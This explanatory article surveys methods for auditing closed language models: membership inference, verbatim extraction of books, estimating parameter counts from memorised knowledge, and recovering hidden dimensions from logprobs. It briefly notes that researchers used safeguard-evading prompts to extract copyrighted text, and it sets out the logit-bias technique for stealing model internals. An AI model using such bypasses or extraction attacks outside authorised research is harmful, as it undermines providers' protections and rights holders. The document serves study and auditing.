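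Another part of the experiment shows how easily a comparison can go wrong. The team inserted some papers as text from their LaTeX source files and held back partner papers as text from PDFs. The twin had trained on neither group, but its scores separated them with an AUC of 0.84 because the two formats look different.

Repetition makes detection much easier. The effect grew in proportion to the number of times a paper appeared in the training data, at least up to 32. The test detected 6% of arXiv papers that appeared once, 14% of those that appeared twice, 41% at four appearances and 79% at eight. The last figures are rough because there were only about 100 pairs at each level, but they suggest that a developer's use of a widely copied text is easier to detect than use of an obscure one.

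Banaei and colleagues put both models through the full official post-training recipe, and 89% of the average membership effect remained. The AUC fell to 0.697, and the documents with the strongest traces were often different from those before post-training.

Later training weakens the trace. Documents inserted near the start of mid-training kept at most 21% of their initial effect, compared with up to 82% for those inserted near the end. Both groups were still about equally detectable in the finished model, because the early documents started with a much stronger effect. The developers steadily reduced the size of the training updates during mid-training, so the early documents were inserted when updates were larger. The experiment doesn't show how much of the effect remains from documents seen early in the four trillion tokens of pretraining.

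Larger models memorise more, so the results for a one-billion-parameter model may understate how well detection can work on them. But the inserted documents always began at the start of a training window, which may make them easier to detect. The experiment also benefited from reference models trained on the institute's exact mix of data. Nobody outside a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic could train a comparable reference for its models.

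### Tests that need only text

When a service returns no usable logprobs, an observer can still check how closely the model's continuations of a text match the original. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (Hallinan, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that gives the model the opening of a document and samples several continuations. For each one, it measures the share of words in the real ending that belong to sequences also found in the continuation, ignoring sequences below a minimum length. The observer can take the highest share as the score, since a model that memorised the passage may reproduce it only occasionally.

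On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the method reached an AUC of 0.64 on WikiMIA, compared with 0.55 for an earlier text-only method that quizzes the model on paraphrases. But Hallinan and colleagues acknowledge that WikiMIA has the date problem described above. A model will do worse at continuing an article about events after its training ended. So they built a harder test from old and new versions of the same Wikipedia articles. This keeps the topics the same, although the newer versions can still mention newer facts.

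GPT-4o and other recent models resisted the attack better than GPT-3.5. Hallinan and colleagues suggest that this reflects improving privacy protection. Alternatively, newer chat models may be more inclined to paraphrase, or filters may block quotations. In either case, the training data could still have left a trace that this method can't detect.

In *Hey, That's My Data!*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025) use fine-tuning services, which some companies offer to let customers train a hosted model further on their own examples. Their method, CatShift, fine-tunes the model on part of a suspected dataset, measures how much its answers change on the rest, and compares that change with the change for a dataset the model has certainly never seen. They expect a larger change for data from the original training because they think fine-tuning reactivates patterns the model had partly lost.

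CatShift reached an AUC of 0.979 on Pythia-410M, an open model, where the members and non-members were random splits of the same sources. This strong result applies to whole datasets, not to single documents. On GPT-3.5, CatShift found a significant difference for books assumed to be members and none for non-members. That comparison is weaker evidence because the assumed members were mostly famous older books and the non-members came out after 2023. The method works only where the developer offers fine-tuning.

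### Why the error rate is hard to establish

In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue that better scores would not solve the basic problem. To show that a result is unlikely to be a false accusation, an author has to know how the model would have scored the text if the developer had left it out:

false-positive rate = probability that the test flags the text, over models trained without it

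An outsider cannot train such models, because the rest of the data and the training procedure are secret and the cost would be enormous. Zhang and colleagues examine three substitutes and reject them all.

One substitute is to test other texts that the developer could not have used, such as articles published later. These may differ from the author's article in date, style, or ways particular to that article. Suppose that half of all possible training runs that exclude the author's article would still make it predictable, but none would make the other unseen articles predictable. Testing the other articles would suggest a false-positive rate of zero, but the true rate for the author's article would be 50%.

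The observer could instead compare texts from just before and just after the model's cutoff date. This removes most of the difference in date, but it works only for texts from that short period. The texts from just before the cutoff would also be missing from the training data if the developer had collected their source much earlier, as Cheng and colleagues found with old copies of Wikipedia.

The third substitute is to compare a published work with unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random, so that "Leo Osborne" was as likely as "Harry Potter". A model trained only on Wikipedia and news would still assign a higher probability to the published version than to a draft about Leo Osborne, because the web is full of material about Harry Potter. Similarly, if ChatGPT can summarise a book, it may have learned the plot from reviews.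 Some authors suing OpenAI have cited such summaries as evidence that it was trained on their books.

Two years earlier, Rezaei and Liu had reported a related problem in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (2022). They found that attacks often flag non-members that closely resemble a real member. In their example, an investigator presents such a test in court, and the defendant discredits it by showing how often it wrongly flags similar records.

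The OLMo 2 experiment avoids some of these difficulties because the team had a twin model trained without the documents. It also supports the general concern, since held-back arXiv papers became more predictable when the model trained on other papers in their field. For closed models, Zhang and colleagues are right that nobody can attach a trustworthy error rate to a membership score. The score could still serve as evidence in a civil case, where the standard of proof is usually "more likely than not", but the court would have to decide how much weight to give it.

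Their first remedy is for authors to plan ahead. Before publishing, an author picks a random string, known as a canary, from a large set of possible strings and hides it in the web page. Later the author checks how predictable each possible string is to the model and ranks them all. If the developer never trained on the page, the ranking cannot depend on which string the author picked, so

false-positive rate ≤ k / number of possible strings

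where k is the lowest rank that the author will count as a detection. With 1,000 possible strings, the chosen one has at most a 1% chance of ranking in the top ten by luck. Nobody has to know anything about the training data for this to hold.

Canaries can't help with anything already published, and a developer's cleaning software may remove hidden text. Ranking the strings requires log probabilities. Since one exposure usually has only a slight effect on the model, an author would probably have to put the same canary on many pages.

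Zhang and colleagues also recommend watermarking, in which the author uses a secret key to favour certain words. A model trained on enough watermarked text will also use those words more often. They cite work that detected this effect when as little as 5% of the training text was watermarked. The method might suit a small fine-tuning dataset, but few publishers could supply 5% of the text in a modern pretraining corpus.

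### Passages that a model reproduces word for word

The remaining remedy works for texts that are already public: get the model to reproduce a long passage. If all the plausible continuations were equally likely, the chance of hitting the real one by luck would be at most roughly

number of prompts tried / number of plausible continuations

If a 50-token passage had just two plausible choices for each token, there would be 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, possible continuations. Someone who tried a million prompts would have about a one-in-a-billion chance of producing the passage by luck.

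Some continuations are so predictable that matching them reveals nothing about a model's training data, such as continuing "1 2 3 4" with "5 6 7 8". Repeating a passage from the prompt reveals nothing either. Short matches are particularly weak evidence. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) compares training passages with similar passages that the model never saw. Given the start of a Wikipedia passage, OLMo 2 32B reproduced the next ten tokens of unseen passages about 24% as often as those of training passages. Counting every ten-token match as memorisation would therefore be wrong in many cases.

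The same comparison can uncover memorisation that sampling would miss. For some books, a passage can count as memorised even if Llama 3.1 70B gives it a probability of only 10⁻²⁷, because comparable unseen passages are even less likely. An observer needs access to the probabilities, which usually requires having the model's weights.

A long match shows that the model learned those words but not where the developer got them, as with the Wikipedia text in FalconRW. In *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) describe an experiment in which a short piece from the opening of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* led Llama 3.1 70B to generate the entire 304-page book. The output matched the real text by 99.2%. Luck cannot explain that, and scattered quotations are an unlikely source for a whole book in order. But the copy the researchers used for comparison,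 from a collection of pirated books called Books3, had British spelling, while the model wrote in American spelling, so the model had probably learned at least some of the text from another copy. An author who wants to prove that a particular copy was used can look for something unique to it, such as a typing error.

A model's failure to reproduce a text is weak evidence that the text was absent from its training data. Lemley and Cooper's other example is Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, which is known from a lawsuit to have been in Llama's training data. The same procedure produced a new story in a similar style. The story included the names James Stark and Sandman Slim, which were not in the prompt, but the model could have learned them from reviews.

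Hosted services add filters that can hide what a model has memorised. According to Lemley and Cooper, researchers have still extracted long stretches of copyrighted books from commercial models. The researchers needed prompts designed to get round safeguards for GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but not for Gemini 2.5 Pro or Grok 3. Carlini, who has co-written many of the best-known extraction papers, warned lawyers in a 2025 article that these studies deliberately look for the worst case. They report the minimum a model has memorised, so they don't show how often ordinary users would see copied text.

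### What verbatim output means in copyright law

In many American lawsuits over AI training, the developer concedes that it copied the works to train the model and argues that this was fair use. Membership inference adds little to such a case. Verbatim output matters more, because it is evidence of whether the model itself contains a copy of the work. If the model does, making or downloading it may infringe copyright, even if nobody prompts it to produce the text.

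Courts have disagreed on whether a model can be or contain a copy of works it was trained on. In November 2025, a Munich court held that ChatGPT contained copies of song lyrics that it had reproduced, a decision now under appeal. The same month, an English court found that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of photographs owned by Getty Images. The two cases involved different laws, kinds of model and evidence. Lemley and Cooper say that American courts have not yet faced the question.

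They expect American courts to ask how easily someone can get the work out of the model. Given any 50-token passage from *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, Llama 3.1 70B has more than a 95% chance of correctly producing the next 50 tokens, so a court would probably say that the model contains a copy of the book. It would probably say that the model doesn't contain a copy of *Sandman Slim*, even though Meta trained on both books.

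The hard cases are works that a model reproduces only once in hundreds or thousands of attempts. If one attempt in 1,000 produces a book, it seems odd to say that the model contains the book but not the other 999 texts. Lemley and Cooper compare this with Microsoft Word, which has all the letters needed to write *Hamlet*, though nobody would say it contains the play. The difference is how much the user has to supply, since a Word user must type the entire play, while a model may need only the first sentence of a book it has memorised.

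*We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues, 2026) objects to treating extraction as proof that the model holds a copy. As Lemley and Cooper summarise the argument, extraction resembles reconstructing a picture from a brain scan, where the signals contain information about the picture but a recognisable image appears only after a further step. They reply that a separate system has to draw the picture from the scan, whereas a language model generates the passage itself. Their reply seems right for long passages extracted with short prompts, because the prompt contains too little information to account for the result. This shows that the model stored the text, but a court would still have to decide whether information stored in this form is legally a copy.

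Lemley has represented Meta, Anthropic and Stability AI in some of these disputes, though he had no clients as of July 2026. He and Cooper consider the practical test the most likely outcome under current law, but an unsatisfying one. The test also makes the answer depend on the state of research. A model that seems to contain no copy of a novel today could be found to contain one next year if someone discovers a better way to extract it.

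## Estimating parameter count from memorised knowledge

A model that can reproduce a novel from a short prompt must have stored the text in its parameters, and a model with few parameters can't store many novels. The same applies to facts. Measuring how much a model has memorised therefore gives a lower limit on its size, even if the developer keeps the size secret.

Two projects from 2026 estimate a model's parameter count from what it has memorised. One asks models obscure factual questions, and the other asks them for the next word in famous texts. Both work fairly well on most open models of known size, but their estimates for some closed models differ by a factor of about 20. Corrections to the scoring and the questions also cut one estimate for GPT-5.5 from almost 10 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion.

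### How much a parameter can hold

One bit of information settles a choice between two equally likely options, and b bits settle a choice among 2^b. If a university could have opened in any of 500 years, its founding year carries log₂ 500, or about 9 bits. Suppose a model knows F facts of b bits each, and a parameter can hold at most c bits. The number of parameters, N, must then satisfy

N ≥ F × b / c

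To measure c, researchers train small models on facts that can't be worked out by reasoning. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) describes one such test using invented biographies. A program picks each person's attributes at random, so a biography contains about 47.6 bits of information apart from the name. After training, the researchers calculate how many bits the model has reliably stored and divide by its number of parameters to get c.

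An estimate of parameter count from memorised knowledge depends on how often the model saw each fact in training. According to *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026), earlier experiments found a capacity of 2 bits per parameter when training repeated each fact 1,000 times, but only 1 bit with 100 repetitions. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models. They trained models on random data, which has no patterns to learn, so any better-than-chance prediction had to come from memory. As they enlarged the dataset, the amount each model memorised rose and then levelled off at its capacity.

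Suppose a model reliably knew a billion of the invented people, which amounts to 47.6 billion bits. It would need at least 11.9 billion parameters at 4 bits per parameter, or 23.8 billion at 2 bits. The higher capacity gives the safe lower limit. The true size is probably well above that limit, because training repeats obscure facts far fewer than 1,000 times and the model also needs parameters for grammar and reasoning.

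However, applying the formula directly to a quiz gives far too low an estimate. A model that knew 1,400 founding years would have stored about 12,600 bits, which needs only about 3,150 parameters. The quiz tests a small sample of what the model knows, and nobody knows how many facts it knows in total. The capacity argument gives a reason to expect larger models to know more, but the estimates come from comparing quiz scores with those of models whose size is public.

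### Why facts rather than skills

In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026; Li of Pine AI, not the Li behind KnowSum) argues that an observer should test a model on facts because facts resist compression. A model that has learned to add can add millions of pairs of numbers it has never seen, so one compact procedure replaces a huge table of answers. Developers can find better ways to teach that procedure and fit it into fewer parameters. But no procedure gives the founding year of a small museum, so the model has to store it.

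If that is right, a reasoning test is a bad measure of size. One published estimate, the Densing Law, is that the capability developers get from each parameter doubles about every 3.5 months. At that rate, a new model would perform like a year-old model about eleven times its size, and an observer who calibrated on the older models would overestimate its size by the same factor.

Li checked this using the scores developers publish for their open models. On 30 models, the logarithm of size explained 52% of the variation in scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and 90% of the variation on his own factual questions. At a fixed size, GPQA scores rose by about two percentage points a month. Scores on SimpleQA, another purely factual test, barely changed, although published scores were available for only ten models.

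He also tested whether models had improved on his questions over time, using 96 open models released between September 2023 and April 2026. The Densing Law would predict a gain of 1.17 points a month for models of equal size, but the measured change was −0.10 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.31 to +0.08. So developers of open models did not get noticeably better at storing facts in parameters during that period. This stability helps the method, but it may not last. A developer that filtered trivia out of its training data to make room for code would produce a model that stored fewer facts than its size suggests.

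### Fitting a line to 89 open models

The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200. Li sorted the questions using six "landmark" models of increasing capability. A question belongs to a landmark's tier if that model answers it correctly and the next weaker one does not.

| Tier | Example | Landmark that answers it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Capital of Norway | Qwen 2.5 0.5B |
| 2 | Composer of the *Enigma Variations* | Qwen 2.5 7B |
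| 3 | Founding year of Hunan Normal University | Qwen 3 32B |
| 4 | Founding year of Lawrence Heritage State Park | Qwen 3 235B |
| 5 | Founding year of Eliot, a town in Maine | Kimi K2.5 (1 trillion) |
| 6 | Research field of the computer scientist Jeffrey Helt | Gemini 3.1 Pro (size unknown) |
| 7 | Country containing Tadekho Hill | None |

GPT-5 wrote 401 of the questions, but about 82% of its suggestions ended up in the two easiest tiers, regardless of the difficulty specified in the prompt. Most of the harder questions came from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and from records of computer scientists. To get full marks on a question about a scientist, a model had to name both the research field and something specific, such as a paper or a co-author.

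In the first version of the paper, from April 2026, a correct answer scored 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −1. The overall score, A, was the average over the seven tiers. Li plotted this against the logarithm of size for 89 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, and fitted a straight line:

A = 0.147 log₁₀ N + 0.132

with N in billions. The line explained 91.7% of the variation in scores. Turned around, it gives an estimate of size:

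N = 10^((A − 0.132) / 0.147)

GPT-5.5 scored 0.719, so the exponent is 0.587 / 0.147, or 3.99, and N is about 9.8 trillion. Li reported 9.7 trillion. He also estimated 5.3 trillion for Claude Opus 4.6, 720 billion for GPT-4o and 65 billion for Claude Haiku 4.5.

The estimate depends exponentially on the score, so an error of five percentage points changes it by a factor of 10^(0.05 / 0.147), or about 2.2, and an error of ten points changes it by a factor of nearly five. When Li left out each open model in turn and predicted its size from the rest, 68.5% of the predictions were within a factor of two and 87.6% within a factor of three. For each closed model, Li gave a 90% range from one third of the estimate to three times the estimate. For GPT-5.5, that range was 3.2 to 28.7 trillion parameters.

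That range is too narrow for the largest models. The estimate for GPT-5.5 was six times the size of the largest open model, and very few open models had a trillion parameters or more. A straight line is also an approximation, because accuracy on each tier follows an S-shaped curve as models grow. The average of seven such curves is roughly straight only across the sizes where some are still rising.

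### The re-analysis

Two outside researchers soon re-ran the published code and found two serious problems. One was that the code replaced every negative tier score with zero, although the paper stated that a tier's score could fall below zero. This affected small models most, because they tend to guess wrongly on hard questions where larger models answer correctly or refuse.

Suppose a small model scores 0.95, 0.85 and 0.30 on the first three tiers and −0.30, −0.60, −0.70 and −0.70 on the rest. Its average is −0.03, but setting the negative scores to zero raises it to 0.30. Raising small models' averages flattens the line, so each extra point of score corresponds to a larger increase in size. This raises the size estimates for the strongest closed models, even though those models have few negative scores themselves.

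The researchers also flagged 131 questions, mostly hard ones, as ambiguous or wrong. In many cases, several scientists or places shared a name. They removed these questions, restored the negative scores, and fitted the line again.

| Model | First version | Re-analysis | Li's later revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41 trillion | 4.7 trillion | 7.3 trillion |
| GPT-5.5 | 9.7 trillion | 1.5 trillion | 4.7 trillion |
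| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.0 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 0.5 trillion |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.7 trillion | 0.7 trillion | 0.8 trillion |

(Gemini 3.1 Pro's figures are too high in every column, because it was the landmark that defined the sixth tier.)

The re-analysis doesn't show that GPT-5.5 has 1.5 trillion parameters, as the researchers themselves warned. Their line fitted the open models less well than the original line did, explaining 81.5% of the variation, and the 90% range widened to a factor of 5.7. Restoring the negative scores made the calculation match the paper's description, but there is no principled way to decide how much a wrong answer should count.

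In his reply, Li accepted the criticisms. He had produced the paper, code and data in about four days with AI agents and without outside review. He then published the results for all twelve combinations of three choices: the penalty for a wrong answer, whether negative tier scores became zero, and whether the line was fitted to all open models or only to mixture-of-experts models. The estimates for GPT-5.5 ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters. Li concluded that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models.

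In every version of the re-analysis, larger open models still knew more, and models of equal size still showed no meaningful improvement over time. The evidence still favours total over active parameters as a predictor of what a mixture-of-experts model knows, though by a smaller margin than the first paper suggested. Most of the open mixtures have similar numbers of active parameters, which makes a strong correlation between that number and knowledge hard to find, but the typical prediction error was only about 13% larger with active parameters than with total parameters.

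### The revised test

Li then revised the paper. Wrong answers now score zero, the same as refusals, so no tier can have a negative score and the question of what to do with one disappears. He also cleaned up the questions. The new line,

A = 0.159 log₁₀ N + 0.242

uses 93 open models and explains 91.0% of the variation. The typical prediction for a left-out model is wrong by a factor of 1.48, and the 90% range is a factor of 3.2 either way. The revision is uneven, however. Its abstract and main table still give the old results, so a reader can find both 9.7 trillion and 4.7 trillion for GPT-5.5 in the same paper.

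A small penalty for wrong answers would have fitted the open models slightly better (93.6%). Li preferred no penalty because it leaves nothing to adjust, which is a reasonable way to stop an author from steering the estimates. But having no penalty still favours some companies' models over others. With no penalty, GPT-4.1 comes out at 2.2 trillion parameters and Claude Opus 4.7 at 538 billion. With a penalty of 1 they tie at 1.2 trillion, and with a penalty of 2 Claude Opus 4.7 is slightly larger. GPT-4.1 almost always answers, even if it has to guess, while Claude Opus 4.7 often declines. We can't tell from the open models which penalty is right for comparing the two, because the line fits them about equally well in all three cases.

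The test underestimates some models mainly because they decline to answer questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 77% of the fifth-tier questions correctly and declined 15%. Its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, answered 15% correctly and declined about 85%. Under the revised formula, their overall scores correspond to 1.1 trillion and 49 billion parameters. Anthropic is much more likely to have made the newer model more cautious than to have cut it to a twentieth of the size. Li therefore treats the estimates for cautious models as lower limits.

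The problem is clearer in an open model, whose size is known. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters. With reasoning switched on, its score implies 2.2 trillion, which is close, but with reasoning off, the estimate falls to 181 billion. The WikiProfile experiment found that models can also fail to recall facts they have stored, which lowers the estimate. Li left some open models out of the original calibration because they refused too often or because post-training had damaged their recall, so the published error rates describe models that mostly lack these problems. An observer can count a closed model's refusals, but can't easily tell whether post-training has damaged its recall.

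Guessing pushes the estimates the other way. On the seventh tier, where every landmark had failed, SmolLM2-360M scored 18% in the revised results with only 362 million parameters. GPT-5.5 scored 20% and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 1%. SmolLM2-360M surely doesn't know nearly as many obscure facts as GPT-5.5, so much of its score must come from lucky guesses or lenient marking. A model could guess that Tadekho Hill is in Canada, for example, without having memorised it. Eighteen points on one tier add 2.6 points to the overall score, which raises the size estimate by about 45%.

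The test may also become less reliable over time. Stanford AIMS Lab's benchmark page *IKP* offers the 1,400 items and models' responses under an open licence. A developer could unintentionally train a model on the answers, which would make the model look larger than it is. Anyone using the method on a new model should write new questions, but would then need to repeat the calibration on open models.

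### Predicting the next word of famous texts

Nikolić tests next-word prediction instead of factual questions, which avoids the marking and most of the refusals. He uses 37 famous texts, including the Bible, *Hamlet*, *Moby Dick* and the United States Constitution. From each text, a program takes 100 random passages at each of six lengths, from 4 to 24 words. It sends each passage to the model five times, with differently worded instructions, and counts the prediction as correct if any reply is right.

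A strong model can often guess the next word without having memorised the text. To allow for this, Nikolić also runs the test on four recent and obscure texts and subtracts the model's accuracy on them. The raw and adjusted figures for each text and length make 444 measurements per model, from 123,000 queries. A standard technique called principal component analysis then finds the weighted combination of these measurements that varies most between models. This produces a single number, z, and a curve fitted to 19 dense open models links it to size in billions:

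N = 41.2 × e^(0.617z)

An increase of one in z therefore multiplies the estimated size by about 1.85. The curve explains 95% of the variation in the logarithm of size. This close fit is evidence that z mostly tracks size, at least among these 19 models. z could have tracked something else, such as length of training, because its calculation doesn't use size.

A separate test compares two models directly. For each text, it averages the difference between their accuracies over the six lengths, which leaves 37 differences. If neither model were better, each difference would be as likely to be positive as negative, so the test flips their signs in many different combinations and counts how often the total is at least as large as the observed one. If this happens less than 5% of the time, the more accurate model is classed as larger. Across all pairs of the 19 models, 91% of these classifications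 were right, and the test found 87% of the pairs in which the first model was larger.

Nikolić's lower bound for a mixture of experts is half the curve's estimate or the size of the largest dense model that the mixture beats in the direct test, whichever is higher. The curve's estimate for Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion parameters, is 667 billion. Half of that is 334 billion, but Kimi K2.5 also beats a dense model with 405 billion parameters, so its lower bound is 405 billion.

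Nikolić reports that the bounds were valid for all 16 open mixtures he tested and ranged from 11% to 86% of the true size. The 86% figure, for Microsoft's WizardLM-2 8x22B, seems to be a mistake. He lists the model at 176 billion parameters, or 8 times 22 billion, but Microsoft built it on Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B, whose eight experts share some parameters, so the total is 141 billion. The bound of 151 billion is therefore slightly too high. The other 15 bounds hold, and the tightest is 60% of the true size.

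To support his assumption that famous texts are about equally common in every developer's training data, Nikolić shows that the same texts tend to be easiest for different models. The rank correlation between two models averages 0.91 for the famous texts and 0.43 for the obscure ones. This support is weaker than it looks, because rankings of just four obscure texts are bound to be erratic and some famous texts may simply be easier to predict. Similar rankings also don't show that each developer's data contains a similar number of copies. If one developer's data contained twice as many copies of every classic, the ranking could be the same even though its model remembered them all better.

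### Comparing the two methods

On open models, each method has failures that the other avoids. Nous Research's Hermes 3 and Hermes 4 each have 405 billion parameters. The revised factual test puts them at 22 billion and 58 billion, while Nikolić's curve was within a factor of two for both, helped by the fact that when he left one out, the other still anchored the top of the curve. Any effect of post-training on a model's willingness to answer may matter less for completing a quotation than for answering a question.

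Two more models allow a small independent check, because Li tested them without assigning them a size and Nikolić lists their true sizes. DeepSeek V3.1 has 670 billion parameters, but its factual score corresponds to 152 billion and the famous-text curve gives 434 billion. MiMo-V2-Pro has a trillion, but its factual score corresponds to about 296 billion and the famous-text curve gives about 198 billion. Both factual estimates are too low by more than the factor of 3.2 that is supposed to cover 90% of cases. Two models are too few to show that this range is wrong, but these results don't support it.

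The next table compares the revised factual formula's size estimates for closed models, based on published scores obtained without extended reasoning, with Nikolić's estimates. Sizes are in billions of parameters.

| Model | Factual questions | Famous texts, curve | Famous texts, lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,260 | 866 | 433 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 760 | 563 | 405 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 240 | 144 | 104 |
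| GPT-4o | 390 | 139 | 111 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2,200 | 122 | 111 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 500 | 21 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49 | 572 | 405 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28 | 99 | 49 |

For the first three models, the two point estimates are within a factor of two, but they differ by a factor of 18 for GPT-4.1 and 24 for GPT-4.1 mini. GPT-4.1 is much larger than Claude Sonnet 4.6 according to the factual questions but much smaller according to the famous texts. None of this contradicts Nikolić's lower bounds for the OpenAI models, because a model with 2.2 trillion parameters has more than 111 billion. But a bound that loose doesn't help a customer judge whether a price is fair.

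If the OpenAI models are mixtures of experts, that would explain part of the gap. Nikolić's curve comes from dense models, and its estimates for the 16 open mixtures were typically a bit less than half the true size, and a fifth in the worst case. Correcting for this would still leave most of an 18-fold gap. OpenAI might have trained its models in a way that makes them worse at continuing quotations, which would make the famous-text estimates too low. It might instead have used data unusually rich in facts, or repeated it more often, which would make the factual estimates too high. GPT-4.1's habit of guessing would raise them further. The outputs alone don't show how much each of these contributes.

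Nikolić suggests that OpenAI has kept its models near a fixed size while Anthropic and Google have let theirs grow, partly because GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 all have the same lower bound. But models of quite different sizes can easily share a bound. These three share one because they all beat Cohere's Command A, which has 111 billion parameters, and failed to beat anything larger. The next dense models on the list have 124 billion and 405 billion. The curve's estimates for the three are also fairly close, at 139, 122 and 163 billion, but their true sizes could be far apart if they are mixtures of experts.

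For Claude Sonnet 4, the estimate from famous texts is more believable than the factual estimate, because the factual test mostly recorded refusals. An observer with both results should check the refusal rate first and give the factual estimate little weight if the model declined most of the harder questions.

### Estimates from price and speed

Before these projects, outsiders mostly estimated size from the price of a service and how fast it produces text. To generate a token for one user, the hardware has to read every active parameter from memory. Ignoring other delays,

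tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / (active parameters × bytes per parameter)

Suppose a provider's machine can read 20 trillion bytes a second, and the service produces 200 tokens a second. The machine can then read at most 100 billion bytes per token. That allows up to 100 billion active parameters if each takes one byte, or 200 billion if the provider has compressed them to half a byte. The observer usually doesn't know which machine the provider uses or how far it has compressed the parameters. Some providers also use a small model to draft several tokens at once for the large one to check. The large model then produces more than one token each time the machine reads its parameters, so the limit no longer holds.

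Price can also help estimate size, since a model with more active parameters costs more to run. But providers spread that cost over many users by batching requests, and the price includes a profit margin that could be large or negative. Li cites an uncertainty of more than a factor of two for estimates of this kind by the research group Epoch AI. He claims a similar range for his own method, so neither is clearly more precise.

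He suggests combining the estimates from knowledge and speed, which makes sense because they have different sources of error. Refusals can distort the estimate from knowledge, while faster chips can distort the one from speed. However, knowledge reflects a model's total parameters and speed reflects its active ones, so for a mixture of experts such as Qwen3-235B-A22B, the first estimate would be more than ten times the second even if both were correct.

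## Recovering model dimensions from probabilities and response times

Estimates of size from memorised knowledge rely on a trend fitted to open models. The hidden dimension, d, is easier to determine, because an observer with enough token probabilities can calculate it algebraically without comparing the model with any other. In 2024 two research teams did this with OpenAI's models, and OpenAI confirmed one team's figures. Providers then restricted their interfaces. A method from 2026 needs much less access but costs far more and is much less accurate.

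### Counting independent directions

The logits are z = Wh, where W has one row for each token, so they depend on only the d numbers in h. The vocabulary is usually much larger than d. In Llama 3.1 8B, the 4,096 numbers in h determine all 128,256 logits.

Suppose that a tiny model has five tokens and a hidden dimension of two. The rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1), (2, −1) and (−1, 1), and three prompts produce the hidden vectors (2, 1), (1, 3) and (3, −1). The logits are then:

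| | Token A | Token B | Token C | Token D | Token E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | −1 |
| Prompt 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | −1 | 2 |
| Prompt 3 | 3 | −1 | 2 | 7 | −4 |

The observer sees this table but not W or the hidden vectors. The third row is twice the first minus the second. Someone who had the first two rows and the first two entries of the third could work out those multipliers and predict the other three entries. The same would be true of the row for any further prompt. The number of independent rows, called the rank, is two here and can never exceed the hidden dimension.

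With a real model, rounding errors mean that no row is an exact combination of the others. The observer therefore calculates the table's singular values, which measure how much the rows vary in each independent direction, and counts how many come before a sudden drop. In the example they are 9.84, 6.10 and 0. Rounding would raise the last slightly above zero, but leave it far smaller than the other two. The method needs more than d prompts and more than d tokens, since a table with 1,000 rows can't have a rank of 4,096.

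Logprobs equal the logits minus a constant that differs from prompt to prompt, so a matrix of logprobs can have a rank one higher than the matrix of logits. Subtracting one token's logprob from all the others for the same prompt removes the constant.

### Measuring OpenAI's models in 2024

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) first tested the method on six open models. For five of them, the estimate was within one of the true hidden dimension. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, the estimate was 757, but the true dimension is 768. The team found that this model's hidden vectors varied in only 757 directions at normal precision. The method therefore measures the number of dimensions a model effectively uses, which can be slightly smaller than the number its designers gave it.

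OpenAI's interface didn't return full sets of logits. It returned the logprobs of the five most likely tokens, and it also accepted a logit bias, a number that the user can add to the logits of chosen tokens before the softmax. Developers use this to encourage or block particular words. The team used it to push unlikely tokens into the top five. If they added B to the logit of token i, and R was the token that had been most likely, then

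z_i − z_R = y_i − y_R − B

where y_i and y_R are the returned logprobs. If B is 20, y_i is −0.01 and y_R is −4.61, the logit of token i is 15.4 below that of R. Each query revealed four tokens in this way, because R took up the fifth place.

The team tried this on five OpenAI models, with the company's permission.

| Model | Hidden dimension | Cost of finding it | Cost of extracting W |
|---|---|---|---|
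| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (1106) | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five hidden dimensions were exactly right and asked the team not to publish the last two. No developer has similarly checked any of the size estimates based on a model's knowledge.

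The same logprobs revealed which type of normalization ada and babbage use. Models rescale the hidden vector before the final multiplication, commonly with either LayerNorm or RMSNorm. LayerNorm also subtracts the vector's mean, which removes one direction of variation. If an observer subtracts the average row from every row of the table, the table's rank falls by one for a model with LayerNorm and stays the same for a model with RMSNorm. The rank fell for both ada and babbage, which indicates that they use LayerNorm.

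Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, independently developed nearly the same method. They collected almost 6,000 sets of probabilities from GPT-3.5 Turbo, at an estimated cost of under $1,000, and found that the singular values dropped between the 4,600th and 4,650th. They treated this as an upper limit and guessed that the model's true hidden dimension was 4,096, because developers often choose powers of two and faulty outputs would add false directions. About 500 faulty outputs would explain the difference.

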